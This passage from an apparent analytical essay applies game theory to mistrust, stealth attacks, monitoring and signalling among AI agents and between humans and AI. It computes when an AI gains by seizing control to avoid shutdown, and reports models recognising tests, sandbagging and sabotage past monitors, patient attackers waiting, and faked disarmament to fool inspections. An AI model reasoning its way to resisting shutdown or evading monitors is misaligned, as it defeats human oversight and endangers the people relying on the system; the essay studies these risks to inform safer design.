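| 30% | 60% |
| 60% | 100% |

In the end every agent attacks, including the 40% that would have tolerated a 30% risk. Because these steps happen in reasoning, an agent that can follow them attacks at its first meeting, before anyone has done anything hostile.

In a second population, 5% are again exploiters, but only 3% are so vulnerable that a 5% risk makes them attack. That brings the total to 8%, and if all the others can tolerate that risk, the process stops. Counting the exploiters would not distinguish the two populations, because the outcome depends on how many agents have thresholds just above the danger already present. In the first population, better backups for the most vulnerable tenth could have raised their thresholds above 5% and kept 95% of the agents peaceful. Even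 the second population is safe only while its members expect it to be, because they would all attack if they all expected everyone to attack.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, worked out when such a contagion takes over completely. In their model, two governments decide whether to buy new weapons. A government that arms pays a cost *c*, which only it knows. If it stays unarmed while the other arms, it loses *d*, and if it alone arms, it gains a small amount *μ*. Governments whose cost is below *μ* arm whatever the other does. Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a government's cost is no higher than *c*. An arms race is certain, however small *μ* is, if

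*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*

The left side is what a government with cost *c* expects to lose by staying unarmed if every government with a lower cost arms. If this loss is always at least as large as the cost of arming, the contagion cannot stop. The condition holds when costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum below *d*. It fails if governments with low costs are rare enough, as in the population where the contagion stops at 8%. Contagion also requires each government to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knows one government's cost, and *μ* is small, the two can almost always find a peaceful equilibrium.

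#### When agents see nearly the same thing

Baliga and Sjöström assume that a player can't infer anything about the other's cost from its own. Two copies of a model that read the same logs are in nearly the opposite position, since each can assume that the other sees almost what it sees. This similarity can remove the peaceful equilibrium, even though one might expect it to make peace easier.

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied players who observe the payoffs with a little noise. They called this a global game, because the players have to consider the whole range of games they might be in. They proved that in games with two players and two moves, as the noise shrinks towards zero, rational players are forced into the risk-dominant outcome.

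For example, suppose an agent that attacks always gets 0, while an agent that restrains itself gets *θ* if the other does too and *θ* − 1 if the other attacks. The tolerance threshold is then *θ*. If *θ* is below 0, an agent should always attack, and if *θ* is above 1, it should always restrain itself. Each agent sees *θ* with a tiny error.

An agent that reads a value just above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that the other agent's reading is lower. If agents with lower readings attack, its risk of being attacked is about 1/2, far more than it can tolerate, so it attacks too. An agent with a slightly higher reading then faces the same problem, and the reasoning repeats for higher readings up to 1/2, where an even chance of attack becomes tolerable. The same kind of reasoning, starting from 1 and working downwards, shows that agents with readings above 1/2 restrain themselves. The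 MIT OpenCourseWare slides give the same cut-off for a version in which the players decide whether to invest.

This is a much harsher standard than the tolerance threshold. With S = −6, two agents could be practically certain that both prefer peace and still attack, because neither can be sure how the other interprets readings slightly worse than its own. Peace survives only if an agent loses more by wrongly attacking than by wrongly holding back. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, extended the result to any number of players and moves, in games where each player has more reason to make a move when others make it. With more players or moves, however, the outcome may depend on fine details of the noise.

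This result does not necessarily hold for every pair of similar agents. The proof assumes that each agent reasons through many steps about what the other would do with a slightly different reading. It also assumes that at some possible readings, attacking is the best move whatever the other does. If everyone knows for certain that no such reading can occur, the reasoning has no starting point. Baliga and Sjöström add that when players' types are independent, small doubts about them usually leave both equilibria in place. A single outcome follows only if the uncertainty is large or the types are closely correlated.

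### Mistrust between states

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built the standard formal model of mistrust between states. Each state is either a security seeker or an exploiter and knows only which one it is itself. Trust is the probability it gives to the other being a security seeker. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set the model out with R = 2, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −1 for a security seeker, and with R and T exchanged for an exploiter. If the states meet once, a security seeker needs trust of at least 1/2 to cooperate. (Kydd's best-known result, on how states can build trust over two rounds, concerns reassurance.)

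Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) gives one reason why fear can grow without psychological bias. A military build-up is evidence of bad intentions if exploiters are more likely than security seekers to build up, even though security seekers sometimes do too.

Kydd also concluded that "tragic" spirals, in which both sides are security seekers, probably make up a small proportion of conflicts, especially as information improves. The earlier figures can illustrate the effect of information. Suppose 20% of agents are exploiters and the threshold is 1/8. If agents know nothing else about one another, everyone attacks, and 64% of the fights are between two security seekers. If each agent instead gets a separate report on the other's type that is right 95% of the time, a security seeker with a favourable report faces only about a 6% risk of attack, mostly from another security seeker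 that has received a wrong report about it. That risk is below the threshold, so it holds back. About 42% of pairs still fight, but only about 15% of those fights are between two security seekers.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute Kydd's conclusion for parties that deal with each other repeatedly. If a party can't tell when the other has misread its behaviour, two security seekers can have a substantial chance of falling into conflict even when misreadings are extremely rare. Kydd's reassuring result is therefore most relevant to single encounters between agents that have good information about each other. The agents described in the previous section often lack that information, because they have known each other only briefly and their instructions are hidden.

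### Mistrust between humans and an advanced AI

Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* also gives a formula for when peace is possible, here between a human authority and a very capable AI. It reduces the AI's incentives to one quantity, Δ, which is how much the AI gains by seizing control rather than continuing to cooperate. Peace can be an equilibrium only if Δ is negative.

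To calculate Δ, suppose the AI earns 1 for every step it keeps running, values each later step at a fraction *γ* of the one before, and faces a probability *p* of shutdown at each step. Taking control costs it *C* once, and ends the danger of shutdown. Then

Δ = −*C* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

For a patient AI with *γ* = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, taking control is worth 99 minus *C*, the cost of fighting, and cooperating is worth 50.25, so the AI should fight if *C* is less than 48.75. For a less patient AI, with *γ* = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, the limit is 3.74. Saklakov represents an aligned AI by making *C* enormous, because harming people or disobeying them goes against its values.

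Saklakov holds Δ fixed when he analyses the game between the two sides, though he acknowledges that it could rise if the AI expected an attack. The security dilemma lies in that feedback. Suppose the patient AI would lose 60 by fighting. At a 1% chance of shutdown, Δ is about −11, so the AI cooperates. If nervous humans raise the chance to 5% to make themselves safer, Δ becomes about +22 and the AI should fight, which leaves them in more danger than before.

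He also assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time and failure meant shutdown, it would be worth at most 49.5 to the patient AI, even if fighting caused it no losses. That is less than the 50.25 the AI gets from cooperating when the chance of shutdown is 1%. The claim that capable AI systems will almost always have a reason to fight therefore depends heavily on how sure they are of winning.

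The third simplification is that each side knows the other's incentives. The humans would have to estimate Δ, and Saklakov argues that computing it for a complex system may be infeasible. The humans have a tolerance threshold too. If wrongly trusting the AI would be 999 times as bad for them as wrongly shutting it down, they should shut it down once they put the chance of betrayal above 0.1%. A negative Δ makes peace possible, but the humans also have to be confident that it is negative.

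Saklakov conjectures, without proving it, that if even one of several advanced AIs had something to gain from taking control, it could draw all the others into conflict. The cascade gives a reason to doubt that this holds in general. One exploiter can set off a chain reaction among parties with low thresholds, but parties that can absorb an attack may be able to keep the conflict from spreading.

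### Changing the assumptions

These models all assume that players are rational. Kydd, in *International Relations Theory*, calls this assumption "clearly false, as a descriptive matter" for states, but thinks it may be close enough in some contexts. Yoder and Haynes tested his model on people in a laboratory. The players responded to incentives in the predicted direction but cooperated significantly less often than the model implies, and fights between two security seekers remained common. If AI agents resemble those players, which experiments would have to test, it takes less mistrust to start a conflict than the models predict.

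An agent also rarely knows its own payoffs exactly. For instance, it may not know whether its backups work. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they do, in which case its payoff from being attacked is 0, and a 10% chance that they don't, in which case its payoff is −60. The average is −6, which brings the threshold back to 1/8. A small chance of ruin can therefore make an agent as quick to attack as a certain but moderate loss, and testing the backups might be enough to make it less likely to attack.

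Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that letting one agent move first and the other respond usually helps prevent conflict, as long as the second agent rarely misreads what the first has done. An attack no longer brings the first agent T, because the second retaliates and both get P. With S = −6, the first agent can tolerate a 30% chance that the other is an exploiter, up from 12.5%. When the chance is below that limit, mutual attack also stops being an equilibrium, so two security seekers can't end up fighting just because each expects it. But if the second agent mistakes restraint for an attack 10% of the time and retaliates, the limit drops to about 22%, and if it does so 20% of the time, taking turns no longer has any advantage.

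All this depends on the victim being able to hit back. In Schelling's game of alternating turns, the first attack ends the game, so taking turns does not reduce the danger. A lockout that removes all of an agent's permissions at once is closer to Schelling's game, while an attack on one of several machines is closer to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's because the victim can still respond.

Finally, the models don't include the option to withdraw. Suppose an agent can save its work and move to another machine, for a payoff of 2 whatever the other agent does. With S = −6, it still attacks if it estimates the risk of being attacked at between 1/8 and 1/2, but above that it leaves, so mutual attack is no longer an equilibrium. If the payoff for leaving is above 2.75, attacking is never the best choice. The agent then cooperates when the risk is low and leaves when it is higher, which means giving up some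 partnerships that would have been peaceful.

Fear may also make a party back down without leaving. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyses a bargaining game in which each side can make a hostile move to strengthen its claim. In this game, hostility encourages hostility only if conflict does little harm to the parties and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise the game resembles chicken, in which a side that expects hostility does better to back down. A spiral of fear is therefore most likely among agents that can lock each other out quickly and with little harm to themselves.

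## How stealth undermines cooperation

Stealth means acting so that others cannot tell the action from innocent behaviour. Unlike in the cases discussed so far, the victim of a stealthy attack does not know it has been attacked. Hammond and colleagues argue that cooperation in many multi-agent systems depends on agents being able to detect hostile acts and then avoid or punish those responsible. They warn that undetectable attacks "could rapidly destabilise cooperation" if nobody acts to prevent it.

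*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* makes a stronger claim. In the first version, from May 2025, Christian Schroeder de Witt wrote that having to suspect teammates of secret malice would destroy trust, and that an agent's best response to what it expects of the others would then probably be not to cooperate. The 2026 revision, which has many more authors, repeats this claim word for word. But it adds that designers can limit the harm a hidden attacker does even if nobody can identify the attacker, and leaves a formal treatment of undetectable threats to later work.

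Two sources show that, under stated assumptions, AI agents can communicate and attack in ways that an observer cannot detect, but neither uses a model to derive how this would affect cooperation. Standard theory helps fill this gap. The theory of repeated games shows how stealth lets exploiters act without fear of punishment, and Bayes' rule shows how it keeps security seekers from learning whom they can trust.

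### Deterrence without detection

Two exploiters would both attack in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but if they meet repeatedly, each has something to lose. Suppose both show restraint until someone notices an attack, then attack in every round after that. Let *h* be the detection rate, the probability that the victim notices a hostile act, and let *δ* be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one.

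An attack gains the attacker T − R straight away. With probability *h* it also ends cooperation, which costs the attacker R − P in every later round. Cooperation holds if

T − R ≤ *δh*(R − P) / (1 − *δ*)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, an exploiter gains 2 by attacking and loses 18 if cooperation ends, so the chance of detection, *h*, must be at least 2/18, or about 11%, to deter it. At that threshold, exploiters would not attack even though eight attacks in nine would go unnoticed.

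That result depends on the agents expecting to interact for many rounds. At *δ* = 0.5, which might describe an agent with an even chance of shutting down after each round, an attacker loses only 2 when cooperation ends, so the victim would have to notice every attack.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. An agent that can't open a file may have run into a rival, a bug or routine maintenance. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the probability that a peaceful round looks like an attack. Now the agents sometimes end up fighting although neither did anything wrong. This makes a peaceful future less valuable, so an attacker has less to lose. The condition becomes

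T − R ≤ *δ*(*h* − *f*)(R − P) / (1 − *δ*(1 − *f*))

With these payoffs, the condition for cooperation simplifies to *h* ≥ 11.1% + 2*f*, where *h* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. At *f* = 5%, the detection rate must be at least 21%, and each extra percentage point of false alarms requires two more points of detection. If more than about 44% of peaceful rounds set off the alarm, cooperation fails even with perfect detection.

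A more sensitive alarm therefore does not always help against stealth. An agent that catches 16% of attacks with 2% false alarms can sustain cooperation, but not if it adjusts the alarm to catch 20% of attacks with 5% false alarms.

An attack is perfectly stealthy if it sets off the alarm only as often as innocent behaviour does, which means *h* = *f*. The right-hand side of the condition is then zero, so exploiters attack no matter how patient they are or how much cooperation is worth to them. The claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* is therefore correct for exploiters.

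#### Punishing the innocent

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied the same problem among firms in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Members of a cartel agree to hold back production to keep prices high, but each sees only the market price, not what the others produce. A low price may mean that someone has cheated, or only that demand was weak. In Green and Porter's model, when the price falls below a certain level, the firms start a price war of fixed length and then go back to cooperating.

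No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war punishes firms that kept the agreement. The firms have to fight these wars anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices were excused. An AI agent could easily convince itself not to follow such a rule. It knows that the other agent had no motive to attack, so it concludes that the alarm must be false and forgives. But if the other agent can predict that it will be forgiven, it does have a motive to attack.

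Still, ending cooperation for good after one alarm is wasteful. At a 5% false-alarm rate, two agents that never attack each other cooperate for only 20 rounds on average before a false alarm makes them fight permanently. An agent with a forgiving strategy punishes for a while and then resumes cooperation. How forgiving the agents can be depends on how well they detect attacks. The table uses the payoffs above and the same false-alarm rate. Full cooperation would be worth 3 per round and constant fighting 1. As before, the averages give later rounds less weight.

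| Detection rate | Shortest punishment that still deters | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 rounds | 2.84 |
| 50% | 4 rounds | 2.73 |
| 30% | 8 rounds | 2.59 |
| 22% | 25 rounds | 2.41 |
| 21% or lower | none is long enough | 1 |

Another way to forgive is to ignore some alarms. At 50% detection, the agents could ignore up to 72% of alarms at random, treat the rest as final, and still deter attacks. At 22% detection, they could ignore hardly any. So stealth does harm well before it becomes perfect, because it forces agents to punish each other more harshly in response to alarms that are mostly false.

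#### Who needs deterring

Security seekers don't need the threat of punishment to hold back. In the assurance game T is smaller than R, so the left-hand side of the condition is negative and restraint is the better choice even if nobody would ever notice an attack. Two agents that are certain of each other's motives and expect restraint from each other therefore have no reason to fear stealth.

But security seekers share their networks with exploiters. Suppose 20% of agents are exploiters. If detection is good enough to deter them from attacking, a security seeker faces little risk from a random partner. If they can attack unseen, they all will, and the risk rises to 20%. A security seeker with a tolerance threshold of 1/8 (12.5%) will then attack too, even though the share of exploiters has not changed.

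Stealth also undoes the benefit of taking turns. If the second agent can't see the first move, it can't retaliate, and the risk of facing an exploiter that the first agent can tolerate falls from 30% back to 12.5%.

However, hiding an attack may make it less profitable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* cites work by Wang and Wellman (2020) on spoofing, a way of misleading other traders in a financial market. A spoofer could adapt to escape improving detectors, but its manipulation became less effective as it adapted. In the repeated game without false alarms, if hiding reduces the gain from an attack from 2 to 0.5, a detection rate of 2.8% is enough to deter it. If other kinds of attack follow the same pattern, moderately good monitoring will prevent more harm than the detection rate alone suggests.

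### Learning from a clean record

An agent that doesn't know its partner's motives can watch how the partner behaves. Suppose it starts with a 20% suspicion that the other is hostile, and its threshold is 1/8, or 12.5%. A hostile agent would try something in every round, and the first agent would notice 30% of the time. For now there are no false alarms. After two rounds without incident, Bayes' rule puts the suspicion at

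0.2 × 0.7² / (0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8) = 10.9%

This is below the threshold, so the agent can now show restraint. But if the agent could never detect a hostile act, a round in which it sees none would be just as likely with a hostile partner as with an innocent one, so its suspicion would stay at 20% however many rounds passed.

Even poor detection lets trust grow, but slowly. An agent that notices 10% of hostile acts needs six clean rounds before its suspicion falls below the threshold, and one that notices 1% needs 56. False alarms also make trust easier to lose. If 5% of peaceful rounds look hostile, one alarm in the first round raises suspicion from 20% to 60%, although 40% of the agents that set off such an alarm are innocent.

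Even when detection works, an agent whose suspicion is 20% and whose threshold is 12.5% should attack in the first round, before it has learned anything. To learn, it has to begin with stakes low enough that it can tolerate being wrong. In the previous section's example, limiting the partner to files that have copies elsewhere might raise S from −6 to 0. The threshold would then be 50%, and the agent could wait and see.

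#### Hostile agents that wait

A patient attacker behaves well until an attack would gain it the most. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* notes that some attacks "may appear benign under any finite observation window". It also describes a network of agents using this tactic against people, building trust through harmless exchanges and saving its rare, damaging moves for critical moments.

If half of the hostile agents wait in this way, the agent in the example needs six clean rounds instead of two before restraint is worthwhile, and its suspicion never drops below 11.1%. If three quarters of them wait, its suspicion never drops below 15.8%, which is too high for restraint to be worthwhile after any number of clean rounds.

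Waiting has drawbacks for the attacker, though. Until it attacks, it does useful work and takes nothing, and its principal may replace it before its chance comes. An agent that waited forever would be harmless. The people who run a system can make waiting less attractive by never letting one agent reach a position where a single attack would gain it far more than usual.

A good record can also go out of date, because an outsider may take over an agent that has been honest until now. Suppose there is a 2% chance of this in each round. If the agent's partner would notice 30% of hostile acts, clean rounds still build trust, although the partner's suspicion never settles below about 6.7%. If the partner would notice none, its suspicion grows every round without any sign of wrongdoing. Starting at 5%, it passes the 12.5% threshold after five rounds.

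#### Models that recognise tests

Developers also rely on clean records when they test a model before release. A good result is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's model showed that it knew it was being tested in about 13% of tests in 2025, by calling out the evaluators or refusing to answer. It generally behaved unusually well after noticing. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to noticing tests, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic suspected a harmless explanation, that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model was at least as well aligned as its predecessors.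 But Anthropic could not rule out that awareness of the tests partly explained the low rate of deception it had measured.

Newer models recognise tests as well. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety lab, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. The tests differed from Anthropic's, so the two percentages do not measure a trend. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November 2026, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the parts of its system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised tests without saying so, which would make a count of explicit remarks too low.

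Suppose a hostile model would give itself away in 30% of the tests that it mistook for real work. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, only 3% of tests expose it. A tester who starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is hostile then needs 19 clean tests to bring that suspicion below 12.5%. Two would be enough if the model could not recognise tests. An agent that stages a temptation to find out whether its partner is honest has the same problem.

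None of these findings shows that the models are hostile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI states that not observing failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

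Those evasions concern monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Forkast reports that monitors that see only the model's actions do better with Astra than with its predecessor. This result matters more for relations between agents, because an agent can usually watch what another agent does but cannot read its reasoning.

### When cooperation survives stealth

The claim that stealth makes non-cooperation the best response is too general. Suppose attacks are undetectable, so that every hostile agent attacks and nobody learns anything. An agent with a threshold of 1/8 should still restrain itself if it thinks only 5% of agents are hostile and expects the rest to restrain themselves. It is already confident enough to justify restraint, even though stealth prevents it from becoming more confident.

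As before, the risk adds up in larger groups, so the same agent should restrain itself with two such partners but attack with three. If attacks leave no trace, low suspicion must be based on something other than the partner's record, such as knowledge of who built and runs the agents.

Limiting the damage works even when suspicion is high. If backups save just over half of the work that an attack would destroy, S rises from −6 to above −3 and the threshold from 1/8 to above 1/5. Restraint then becomes reasonable for an agent that is 20% suspicious, even though it has learned nothing about its partner. The 2026 revision of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* similarly recommends that high-stakes systems constrain permissions, resources and shared data to limit the worst harm an unidentified attacker could do. Hammond and colleagues suggest working out how much harm an adversary could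 do while remaining undetected.

The effect of stealth also depends on what the attacker hides. An agent that loses its access will notice, so in a lockout the attacker can hide only its preparations or its identity. Hidden preparations deprive the victim of warning, which makes striking first more tempting. If the attacker hides its identity, the victim knows it was attacked but not by whom. A victim that then responds like Green and Porter's firms punishes everyone, including agents that would have helped it. A victim of data theft may never find out that anything happened, so the calculations for perfect stealth apply most directly to cases like this.

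Monitors can sometimes detect hidden behavior by examining multiple agents or messages together. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* points out that some attacks consist of steps that each look harmless, and become visible only when someone combines records from the whole system. It also cites methods for detecting secret communication by its consequences. A platform operator can do this far more easily than an agent that sees only its own dealings. But the paper warns that some attacks would escape even an observer who saw everything.

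### Teams with a possible traitor

Computer scientists have long studied a version of this problem. In 1982 Leslie Lamport and colleagues described generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. A "Byzantine" agent, named after these generals, may do anything at all, because it has broken down or an attacker controls it. Without signed messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if fewer than a third of all the generals are traitors.

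Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, studied teams of agents that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. At the start of each game, each agent is randomly made loyal or a traitor, and loyal agents do not know which the others are. Traitors follow a strategy meant to make the team's reward as low as possible.

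Earlier methods prepared agents for this by treating every teammate as a possible adversary throughout the game. Li and colleagues consider this too cautious, since an attacker is unlikely to control the whole team. Their agents instead update their beliefs about each teammate as the game goes on, cooperate with those that seem loyal, and guard against those that don't. Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, this approach does at least as well as the earlier methods because the beliefs converge on the truth.

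That convergence requires traitors to behave differently from loyal agents, which stealth prevents. In this game, a traitor's only aim is to lower the reward that the team is trying to raise, so it can't imitate a loyal agent forever, but it could do so until a critical moment. The agents also can't apply Bayes' rule exactly, because they don't know one another's strategies. Instead, they estimate the probabilities with a neural network trained on games in which the researchers labelled the traitors.

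Li and colleagues tested the method in a simple matrix game, a foraging game and a battle in the video game StarCraft II, with at most one traitor per team. Against traitors trained to do as much damage as possible, the team did about as well as one that knew who the traitor was. Without a traitor, it cooperated as well as a team using a standard method that takes no precautions. Across a wider range of problems, including noisy observations and allies that act at random, the method's average reward exceeded that of the other methods by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft II.

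In the StarCraft battles, agents protected one another better when they kept track of their beliefs about who was loyal. In one game, agents trained under fixed suspicion mistook an advancing traitor for an ally coming to help. Two of them, both at half health, fell back to draw the enemy after them. This exposed a weaker teammate, which the enemy killed at once. When agents kept track of who was loyal, those low on health retreated while a healthy one moved forward to shield them.

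So agents can suspect a teammate of secret malice without giving up cooperation, at least in a team like this. But the setting leaves out much of the security dilemma. The loyal agents share one reward, so none of them gains from attacking another out of fear, and caution towards a suspect doesn't provoke the suspect. Li and colleagues also assume that an agent's type can't change during a game. On a network where an outsider can redirect an agent halfway through a task, a correct belief about that agent may become false.

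#### From trained teams to language models

Most systems that combine several language models are not designed to handle malicious agents. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) finds that they generally treat wrong answers as honest mistakes, and describes two exceptions. BlockAgents has the models debate a proposed answer over several rounds, requires a majority vote and keeps a record that reveals tampering. Trusted MultiLLMN gives more weight to the votes of agents with a better reputation. An attacker could exploit Trusted MultiLLMN by first earning a good reputation.

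Language models may cope with malicious agents better than simpler programs do. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) compared the two in groups of seven across several network layouts. The groups of traditional agents had two malicious members, close to the classical limit of a third, while the groups of language models had six. The language models were still more reliable, possibly because they can judge an answer on its merits, while a simpler program can only count how many others agree with it. The paper also proposes a protocol that gives more weight to agents whose answers seem more credible.

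*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) starts from the point that an agent cannot tell a trustworthy message from a traitor's by looking at the messages it receives. Unreliable answers can therefore spread to agents that would otherwise have been right. Honest agents using the paper's method can contain the traitors' influence if the network of who can communicate with whom meets conditions the paper sets out. The paper's tasks have objectively checkable answers.

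*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* is much more pessimistic about the classical guarantees. These guarantees assume that agents behave predictably, that others can verify what they do, and that the number of traitors is fixed and known. But language models respond partly at random, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and a compromised model may go wrong gradually. The number of traitors can also grow while the system runs if malicious instructions spread between agents. The survey cites a proof by Jo and Park that such agents need new methods of verification, which no classical protocol provides.

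The network conditions do not remove these objections, but the objections matter less when agents only have to agree on an answer that someone can check. A group can reject a wrong answer to a mathematics problem without finding out who lied. But an agent cannot check in advance whether its neighbour will lock it out, and by the time it finds out, it may be too late to respond.

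## How an agent could show that it is trustworthy

When an agent cannot find out for itself what its neighbour will do, the neighbour may still be able to show that it is harmless. The easiest thing it can offer is a promise. Economists call such a promise cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by making it and nobody enforces it.

### What a promise is worth

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise of restraint can be worthless even between parties that both want peace. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain his argument in *Cheap Talk* with a stag hunt. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. These payoffs give a tolerance threshold of 1/8, the same as in the lockout example with S = −6.

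Artemis says that she will hunt stag. Even if she secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because Artemis then gets 8 instead of 7. She would say the same thing whatever she planned, so Calliope learns nothing from it. The same is true in every assurance game. T is always greater than P, so an agent about to attack prefers a victim that holds back. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, notes that Harsanyi and Selten used the same example to contrast risk dominance with the outcome that gives both players their highest payoff.

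Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Artemis's promise is self-committing, because if Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis does best to hunt stag too. But it isn't self-signalling. A promise of restraint in a prisoner's dilemma has neither property.

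Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk would still do a lot to bring about the stag hunt. Rational players can always treat messages as noise, but Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd between people who share a language. Listeners normally start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A security seeker has a good answer, since it would break its promise only out of fear that the listener did not believe it.

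Exploiters can make the same promise, though. Farrell and Rabin compare two job applicants. One would hate a job that was too hard for her, so an employer can believe what she says about her ability. The other wants the harder job whether or not she can do it, because it pays more, so the employer can't learn anything from her claim, just as other agents can't learn anything from an exploiter's promise.

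Promises can therefore reduce an agent's fear that the other will attack out of fear, but not its fear that the other is an exploiter. If 5% of agents are exploiters and the threshold is 1/8, peace is already possible, and an exchange of promises may be enough to make security seekers expect it. If 20% are exploiters, they promise restraint like everyone else, so suspicion stays at 20% and a security seeker should attack whatever it has heard.

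### Sacrifices that an exploiter would not make

A costly signal is an act that is worthwhile for a trustworthy agent but not for an exploiter. Requiring a large sacrifice is not enough to separate the two. Suppose agents that don't trust each other fight and get 1 each. A security seeker that is trusted gets 4 from peace, a gain of 3, while an exploiter that is trusted gets 6 by attacking its partner, a gain of 5. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the exploiter would also deter the security seeker, which has less to gain from being trusted.

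If the agent gives up the permissions that let it strike, its payoff falls by 2 because it also needs them for its work. An exploiter that can't strike gets only peace, which it values at 2.

| | Security seeker | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| No trust, so both sides attack | 1 | 1 |
| Trust, with the ability to strike | 4 | 6 |
| Trust after paying a fee of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust after giving up the ability to strike | 2 | 0 |

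The fee attracts exploiters rather than security seekers, while the sacrifice is worthwhile only for security seekers. The sacrifice separates the two types if an agent loses between 1 and 3 by making it. If the loss were less than 1, exploiters would disarm too. Their partners would then learn nothing about their motives, but would be safe while the disarmament lasted.

Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are. Charles Glaser makes a similar argument about states in an essay for GW Research (2011). When a state that would otherwise have armed for its own security instead responds to restraint with restraint, it signals that it is not motivated by greed.

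Restraint can itself be the sacrifice. In Kydd's model, two parties meet twice, and the stakes of the first meeting are *α* times those of the second. A party that holds back in the first meeting risks an attack and gives up a chance to exploit the other. Let *t* be the trust each has in the other at the start. With the payoffs given earlier for this model, and *t* below 1/2, first-round restraint identifies a security seeker if

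2*t* ≤ *α* ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

If the stake in the first meeting is below the lower limit, an exploiter loses so little by behaving well that it waits to exploit the other agent in the second, where more is at stake. If it is above the upper limit, the risk is too great even for a security seeker. A suitable stake always exists, so Kydd concludes that security seekers can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. But the range shrinks quickly as trust falls. If trust is 1/3, the first meeting can matter anywhere from two thirds as much as the second to twice as much. If trust is 10%, it has to matter between 20% and 25% as much, and agents that don't know each other's payoffs could easily end up outside that range.

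People do have trouble with it. Yoder and Haynes had 321 subjects play this game for money. Players who showed restraint in the first round were security seekers less than 60% of the time when that round's stakes were lowest and nearly 85% of the time when they were highest, so restraint was a more informative signal when it cost more. But when players knew that only a third of the others were likely to be security seekers, pairs of security seekers still ended up in conflict 60% to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes.

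Scholars of international relations disagree about how often states can send such signals. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when defence looks different from attack and neither has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, everyone chooses defensive weapons, so others can learn little about a state's motives from that choice. Similarly, if a system made backups easy, exploiters would make them too, so others could learn little about an agent's motives from its backups. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic and finds that great powers are always in the dilemma and almost always compete. Glaser expects competition under some conditions and cooperation under others. AI agents may have one advantage over great powers, because the people who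 design a system can decide which sacrifices it allows agents to make.

#### When an exploiter can fake the sacrifice

An agent may delete its administrator account in full view and keep a secret second one. Suppose this deception lowers the exploiter's payoff by 2, as the real sacrifice would. The exploiter then ends up with 4 if the deception succeeds. If an inspection exposes it, the two sides fight and the exploiter ends up with −1. When inspections expose a share *d* of such deceptions, the exploiter's average payoff is 4 − 5*d*. This falls below 1, the payoff without trust, once *d* exceeds 60%.

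If an exploiter gives up nothing to deceive, the deception is worth 6 − 5*d*, which is more than 1 unless inspections catch every exploiter, so every exploiter would try it. Inspections would not deter exploiters, but they could still screen out some of them. If 20% of agents are exploiters and inspections expose 60% of those, about 9% of the agents that pass are exploiters, which is below the threshold of 1/8 (12.5%). If inspections expose none, a sacrifice gives the observer no more evidence of trustworthiness than a promise does.

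An agent can easily fake giving up a tool, because deleting one copy does not delete the others. A platform operator can help by removing the agent's permission to use the tool and confirming this to the other agents, provided they trust the operator.

### Programs that read each other

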